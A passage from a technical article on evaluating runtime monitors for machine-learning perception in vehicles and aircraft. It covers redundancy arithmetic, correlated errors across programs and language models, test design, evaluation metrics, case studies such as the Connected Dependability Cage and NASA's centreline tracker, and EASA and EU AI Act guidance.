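The high accuracy for output faults partly reflects how rare they were. The published precision and recall imply that only about 7% of the output failure modes were active, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been about 93% accurate. By the same calculation, the factor graph found 98 of 146 output faults and reported 17 that did not exist. It was worse at detecting whether anything was wrong than a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever a test failed, partly because it treated some failed tests as false alarms. A car could use the simple rule to raise the alarm and the factor graph to locate the fault. The factor graph took less than a millisecond per sample.

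The theoretical guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If the tests always detect a fault, this graph is 5-diagnosable. The figure falls to 3 if a test can pass when all the faults it checks are active, and to 0 if it can pass when any of them is active. Real tests can easily be this weak. The test for missed obstacles only compares how many obstacles two sensors report, so it passes if the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a nonexistent car elsewhere.

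In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the test between them failed and the monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and the car needed only about one second to stop. But for a few metres the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the lidar missed it. Their outputs both showed an empty road, so the tests passed and the alarm stopped.

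Locating a fault can also prevent unnecessary stops. According to *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), perception failures are so frequent that a car cannot switch to its fallback for each one. The paper's monitor uses the identified faults to construct a plausible version of the real scene, and raises an alarm only if the planned path would be dangerous in that scene.

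### The arithmetic of combining monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures, and the system raises an alarm when either one does, so it misses a failure only when both monitors miss it. If their misses are independent, the system misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of failures. If they always miss the same failures, the system misses 10%, and the second monitor catches no additional failures.

The next table assumes that each monitor also flags 1% of acceptable cases and that all errors are independent.

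| Alarm rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

If the monitors always erred together, every row would show 10% and 1%. False alarms add up over tests as they do over the steps of a robot's run. Eighteen independent tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would together flag 16.5% of acceptable cases. A designer should also compare adding a second monitor with the simpler option of lowering the first monitor's threshold until its false alarm rate is also 2%.

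Most real pairs fall between independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two monitors that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

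With three monitors, the correlation between each pair is not enough to determine how often a two-of-three vote will miss a failure. If each monitor misses 10% of failures and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, each pair will miss 3.7% of failures together. The vote would also miss 3.7% if all three monitors missed those same failures. But if no failure were missed by all three, each pair would outvote the third monitor on a different 3.7% of failures. The vote would then miss 11.1%, more than a single monitor does.

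### Do separate systems fail separately?

The case for redundancy usually assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on one million random cases and compared their results with a reference program's.

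The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake.

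Redundancy would still have made failures much rarer. The published counts imply that a single program failed in about 702 cases per million on average, while two or more of three randomly chosen programs failed together in about 37. A single program therefore failed roughly 19 times as often as a majority vote of three would have. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one case per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

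Cost used to limit experiments with N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to try them again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Whether those versions fail independently depends partly on how similar the models' errors are.

Large language models often make very similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

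Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of these items were open to interpretation, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

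Average correlation can also understate the risk that every model fails, for the reason the three monitors illustrate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together. All 67 models were wrong together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

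These experiments used text, and the errors of perception networks may overlap more or less. Overlap is still a concern, because the five Glow models that Nalisnick and colleagues averaged shared the same error.

### Making monitors more diverse

Adding a different network trained on similar data provides only weak diversity. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that learn the same wrong label, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to pair models from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations to judge whether a claim is true. In one version, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. Replacing the models' own answers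 with these classifiers reduced shared errors more, from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the classifiers were more accurate. Making a second monitor more accurate can therefore help more than choosing one from a different model family.

Two scores computed from the same network, such as one from its features and one from its logits, also share whatever that network failed to learn. Adding a different kind of sensor removes more of the shared causes of failure. Direct sunlight can blind a camera, for example, while a radar still measures distance correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that sensor redundancy may not catch. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, and bad weather can interact with a worn or misaligned sensor to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

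A monitor that works on a different principle adds another kind of diversity. For example, a check that no pedestrian moves thirty metres between two frames does not depend on training data, so a pedestrian's unfamiliar coat cannot cause it to fail. But the check relies on a tracker, and if the monitored system uses the same tracker, mistaking one pedestrian for another can affect both.

Monitors with no parts in common can still tend to miss the same failures, because the same conditions can impair them all. Suppose that two monitors each miss 5% of failures in clear weather and 50% in fog, independently within each condition, and that a tenth of failures occur in fog. Each misses 9.5% overall. If their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same failure 0.9% of the time. The true rate is 2.7%, and in fog it is 25%. A developer therefore has to measure overlap separately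 for each condition.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) applies this approach to driverless freight trains. The system has two channels with separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, and the channels do not communicate. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still affect both cameras, so the assessment treats bad weather as a common cause of failure and tests the channels for independence only in good weather.

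### Measuring the overlap

The most direct way to test whether two monitors miss failures independently is to run both on the same known failures and count how many each one misses and how many both miss. If each misses 100 of 1,000 failures and the misses are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same failures. If both miss 37 instead, the correlation is 0.3 and the chi-squared statistic is 90, far above the 3.84 needed to reject independence at the 5% level. The failures should come from separate drives.

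A more practical figure is the share of the better monitor's misses that the other monitor catches, here 63 out of 100. Gorbett and colleagues call this share coverage and found that it averaged only about 40% for their classifiers. With three or more monitors, a developer also has to count the cases that all of them miss.

It is harder to measure whether two monitors miss failures independently when both miss few of them. If each misses 10 of 1,000 failures and their misses are independent, we would expect both to miss the same failure 0.1 times. Observing no joint misses is poor evidence of independence, because there would usually be none even if they were five times as likely.

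Gorbett and colleagues also showed how to detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. They give both models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as two correct answers.

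The same idea could apply to label stability. If two detectors both label an object a car in one frame and a cyclist in the next, both must have been wrong in the same frame at least once, whatever the object is. A developer could count such cases on unlabelled video. The count would miss cases where both detectors label a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

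*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Clausthal University of Technology that combines redundancy with a check for unfamiliar scenes. The design uses two monitors with different responses.

The Function Monitor compares the object lists of several learned perception models. It considers only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, whose size and shape depend on speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. If the models' classes, distances or box sizes differ by more than limits set in a hazard analysis, the monitor raises an alarm, and a voter excludes the model that disagrees with the majority.

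The Anomaly Monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. If the image does not, the design switches to a fallback that uses no machine learning. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording that developers can use for retraining. If the car cannot resolve a problem itself, a remote operator can change its settings, stop it or drive it.

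The Anomaly Monitor grew out of work by Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*. They trained autoencoders on seven of the ten handwritten digits and treated the other three digits, along with letters, as unfamiliar. An ordinary autoencoder can detect letters because it reconstructs them poorly, but it can miss new digits because their strokes resemble those of the training digits. Their improved version measures how the reconstruction error affects the classifier's output, and it detected all the unfamiliar images in this small experiment.

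Aslam and colleagues tested the newer design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. To test the Function Monitor, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera-based model labelled the box a truck, while the lidar-based model assigned it no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the test could not show whether the voter would exclude the faulty model.

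In the test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that recording and retraining can work for a repeated scene, but a different person in a different place would have been a harder test. Once the monitor no longer triggers a stop, the car's ordinary planner has to brake for the person.

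Both tests were demonstrations and produced no miss rates or false alarm rates. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and did not validate the automatic switch to the fallback. The fallback works on a different principle from the learned models but shares the lidar with one of them, so a lidar fault could disable both. If both perception models missed an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street, neither monitor would necessarily detect the error, because the models' outputs would agree and the scene would not be unusual.

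## Testing whether a monitor works

The two emergency stops in the Volkswagen demonstrations show that a monitor can work, but not how often it fails. Someone who has to accept or reject a monitor can find out as follows:

1. Fix the version and settings of the learned component, and define what counts as a wrong output. Retraining changes the component's errors, so it calls for a new test.
2. List the threats from the safety analysis, such as ordinary errors, new classes, bad weather and sensor faults.
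3. Collect labelled cases of each threat and of normal operation, from drives or flights that nobody used to build or tune the component or the monitor.
4. Run the component and the monitor together, with the threshold and any persistence filter that the finished system will use.
5. For each threat, count the errors caught, the errors missed, the false alarms and the correct outputs left alone. Record the delay before each alarm.
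6. Compare the results with limits chosen before the test.

The definition in step 1 can change the result. When Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a runway detector, they counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. Under the usual limit of 50%, some of the detector's errors would have counted as correct outputs, and any alarms on them as false alarms. Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers should verify a safety-critical model before release, using data that its developers did not have during training.

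The number of cases limits what a test can prove. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59 independent failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%, because a monitor that missed 5% would catch all 59 less than one time in twenty. If the monitor misses one failure, the tester needs 93 cases to reach the same conclusion. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the tester needs 299 cases without a miss. Three hours of driving without a false alarm are enough to show, also with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below one an hour, if false alarms occur independently. Each threat needs its own cases, because a monitor that catches every blurred image can still miss every image of a new class.

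### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Most papers summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a more suspicious score than a random acceptable case. Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which is the share of acceptable cases the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of failures. Many papers on unfamiliar inputs instead count an accepted familiar input as the "positive", so the same name refers to the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

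Both measures can favour the wrong monitor. Suppose monitor A scores every failure above 98% of acceptable frames but below the other 2%, perhaps those with sun glare. Monitor B scores half of the failures above every acceptable frame but cannot distinguish the other half from acceptable frames.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate when 95% of failures are caught | 2% | 90% |
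| Failures caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 0% | 50.5% |
| Failures caught at a 0.01% false alarm rate | 0% | 50% |

At 30 frames a second, a 2% false alarm rate means 2,160 false alarms an hour. If the car can tolerate only half as many, monitor A is useless because it has no good threshold below a 2% false alarm rate, while monitor B still catches half of the failures. The AUROC does not show this difference because it averages over every threshold, including those that flag a third of all acceptable frames. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not ensure that a developer can find it.

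### Wrong outputs or unfamiliar inputs

A tester also has to decide which cases the monitor should have flagged. Many researchers mix the component's own test images with images from another dataset, then measure how well the monitor separates the two. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that testers should instead measure how many of the component's wrong outputs the monitor catches.

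One of their reasons is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Nobody can say at which factor the images became out-of-distribution, but the labels show whether each output was right.

Their other reason is that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors. They tested this on three image datasets, each with two networks and nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with altered images and three with adversarial attacks. Since they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged all the unfamiliar images and nothing else. On new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar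 images. On altered and attacked images, the detector missed a larger share and also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every image from a new class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, the perfect detector misses 700 of 10,700 errors, or 6.5%. If only 1% of inputs on a real road are from new classes, the same detector misses about 87% of the errors. A tester should report the miss rate for each threat separately, or weight the threats by how often each will occur in use.

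The choice of task also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues ranked six monitors on both tasks and got different orders. The box method of Henzinger and colleagues caught the most errors but not the most unfamiliar inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by the usual benchmark, which tests detection of unfamiliar inputs, could have picked one that caught fewer errors.

Counting errors also has a drawback. A component can be right about a strange input by luck, and an alarm on that input then counts as false even though an engineer might want it. The list of threats is therefore still useful when the tester counts errors. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing every threat from the safety analysis, since a monitor can catch errors better under some threats than others.

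### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Some errors matter more than others, and some alarms cost more than others. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety that a perfect component would give minus the safety of the monitored system.
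- Availability cost is how much of its task the system completes without the monitor minus how much it completes with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. The tester has to define "safety" and "task", most simply by counting frames. The invented monitor from the first section checked 1,000 frames, caught 40 of 50 errors and raised 19 false alarms. If every error is equally dangerous and every false alarm equally disruptive, its safety gain is 0.040, its residual hazard 0.010 and its availability cost 0.019.

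Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, and their results show how much these definitions matter. In each of 53 runs of 220 frames, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The runs included 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when a detector's bounding boxes were inconsistent from frame to frame. The researchers scored the same monitor in two ways.

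| What the tester counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames and false alarms | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little loss of availability. But the car had an accident in 15% of the runs without the monitor (about 8 of 53), and the monitor prevented only half of these accidents. The car also lost 80% of its driving time, because a single false alarm early in a run stopped it for good. Tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to keep the car parked would on average have prevented as many accidents, with a loss of at most half of the driving time. The car would have lost less time if it could have driven on after a false alarm, so the result applies to this monitor combined with a permanent stop.

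False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency drone landings. The monitor examines each proposed landing zone at higher resolution and rejects it if it seems to contain a road or a building. It rejected 80.5% of the unsafe zones, but it removed only about a third of the hazard when they scored the place where the drone finally landed (safety gain 0.108, residual hazard 0.212). When the monitor rejected every zone, including good ones, the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was.

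*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a driving monitor, and Dario and colleagues used them for their runway detector, which was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images of landings. They tried three monitors, separately and together. One checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned range for landing. Another checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and the third used the box method. The last column below shows the calculated safety gain from the same number of alarms placed at random.

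| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they flagged about 41% of all images. Only the box method did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues note that the combined safety gain is almost the sum of the individual gains, and conclude that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because the same would be true of three monitors that raised alarms at random. The researchers acknowledge that the availability cost is still too high for a safety-critical system.

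### Late alarms

An alarm that comes too late to prevent an accident should count as a miss. For each failure, the tester can measure the time from the first wrong output to the alarm and compare it with the longest delay that still leaves time to brake or recover. An average delay can hide late alarms. If nine alarms take 0.2 seconds and a tenth takes 3 seconds, the average is 0.48 seconds, which meets a half-second limit even though one alarm in ten is far too late. The tester also has to decide how early an alarm may come and still count.

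Recorded data cannot fully show whether an alarm comes in time, because the recording does not change when the system brakes. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues, who found safety violations in simulation that tests on recorded data had not revealed. But a simulator differs from the real world and may leave out the threats that matter most, so a monitor needs to be tested both in simulation and on recorded data.

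### Choosing the test data

A monitor's good result on one type of unfamiliar data is little evidence that it will do well on others, as the tests of likelihood scores on house numbers and faces showed. Dario and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they artificially damaged their runway images. The table shows how the monitor of image statistics performed on two kinds of damage.

| Damage | Images with detector errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
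|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mildest level | 31.9% | all | nearly all |
| Frosted blur, middle level | 38.6% | 16% | 22% |

The monitor's perfect score on noise means little because it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the detector handled correctly. On frosted blur, it did slightly worse than random alarms. A tester who tried only noise would have reported that the monitor caught every error.

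Inserted faults are often too easy to detect because they leave obvious traces. Noise, for example, adds edges and entropy to an image, and this monitor measures both. Gilpin's test with inserted label errors had a similar weakness. Real errors from the component's own logs make a harder test, though they take longer to collect. If the tester has to insert faults, the mildest ones that still cause errors are the most informative.

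Test images can also resemble the training images too closely. Images of one runway look very similar, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. Dario and colleagues therefore used 22 runways for training, another 5 for validation and 79 others for the final test. For a car, the equivalent is to put all the images from one drive or town in the same set.

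Developers can also inflate a result by tuning the threshold on the same threat used for testing. Dang and colleagues tuned thresholds for 24 monitors (four scores on six image classifiers) against nine threats. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat used in the test. But a monitor is supposed to catch unforeseen threats, so they doubt that published results that rely on such examples carry over to real use. Their statistical tests compare ranks, so they don't measure how much the examples help.

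Adding the eight other threats to the tuning data did not solve this. Familiar data alone did at least as well if the threshold maximised the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. The choice of target matters too, because when Dang and colleagues first maximised the F1 score, 116 of 864 experiments ended with a threshold that rejected every input. A developer can test for unforeseen threats by leaving one out of the tuning, for example by setting the threshold without images of fog and then testing in fog.

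### NASA's runway centreline tracker

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes how NASA researchers analysed a learned component and derived a monitor from the results. The system is a version of the taxiing aircraft from earlier sections, with a camera on the right wing and a neural network that estimates heading as well as distance from the centreline. The system's designers gave the researchers two trained networks.

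They tested the complete system in the X-Plane flight simulator, counting a run down the runway as safe if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the centreline. Each run took about three minutes, so they could not try every combination of starting position, light and camera fault. Their program, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next conditions to test. It concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where another run is most informative. The analysis led directly to several of the monitor's rules.

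| Finding | Rule for the monitor |
|---|---|
| The aircraft could stray too far if it started too far off the centreline or at too great an angle | The starting position and heading must lie inside a safe region |
| Performance was best around noon and fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow lay on the runway | Operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Network 1 was less accurate on one side of the centreline, and network 2 far out on the other | Use the network that suits the current side |
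| Dirt on certain parts of the lens misled network 1 much more than network 2 | Switch to network 2 when dirt appears there |

The designers trained the analysed network only on images taken at 9 a.m., which explains its trouble with afternoon shadows. The time rule seems too lenient, since it permits half an hour of operation after performance begins to fall. The controller compensated for both networks' errors and kept the aircraft on course, so testing the networks alone would have made the system look less safe than it was.

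The full monitor uses the R2U2 program to check 28 rules against signals that it reads once a second. They cover the aircraft's movement, the network's outputs, the conditions and the camera. One rule forbids the network's estimates from staying frozen for long, another forbids them from jumping around, and a third limits how often the system may switch between components. If neither network meets the requirements, the system switches to a fallback.

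Under one safety rule, if the aircraft is near the right edge and still pointing right, the monitor waits ten seconds before reporting a violation. At an assumed speed of 5 metres per second and a heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, the aircraft drifts another 4.4 metres in that time. The wait must therefore begin at least 4.4 metres inside the 12-metre limit, with more room for the recovery.

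He and Schumann measured how the system performed in different conditions, but they report neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for the monitor. They made the rules ignore short lapses to avoid too many false alarms, but don't say how many remain. Their work is therefore good evidence for how to find a monitor's limits, but not for how well this monitor works. The next step would be to compare repeated new runs with the monitor on and off. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Cofer and colleagues did this with another monitor for a taxiing aircraft, and it prevented every runway exit in their experiments. A monitor that never let the aircraft move would also prevent every exit, so such a study should also report how much the monitor reduces the aircraft's availability.

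### What the aviation guidance asked for

He and Schumann worked from the 2021 guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human. The objectives that He and Schumann list from it ask an applicant to do the following, among other things:

- define measures of the component's performance and reliability
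- assess the safety of the whole system
- record the range of inputs and operating conditions behind the training and test data
- give quantifiable guarantees of how the model will perform on new data
- evaluate the trained model on test data
- decide whether the evidence about the model is sufficient, and if not, reduce the remaining risk by other means

A runtime monitor is one of these other means. None of the listed objectives sets a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate, so the applicant has to derive both from the system's safety assessment.

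EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* later extended the guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI systems work together. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance on runtime monitoring lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation", the model's internal picture of the scene. Methods for monitoring inputs and outputs are well established. The paper proposes monitoring the internal picture by checking whether the features the model needs for its answer are present, and discarding the answer if they are not.

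### Rules still in preparation

EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules. Its notice of proposed amendment contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) describes the proposal as a general framework for Levels 1 and 2, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still moving towards these specific requirements in September 2026.

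The AI Act applies to aircraft and cars mainly through the rules for each sector. Its requirements for high-risk systems include record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, which can be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans. It sets no error rates for monitors. The EU Council gave final approval to a simplified version of some of the Act's rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so older summaries of its deadlines may be out of date.

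In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before agreement is reached on a full standard, and it is not law.
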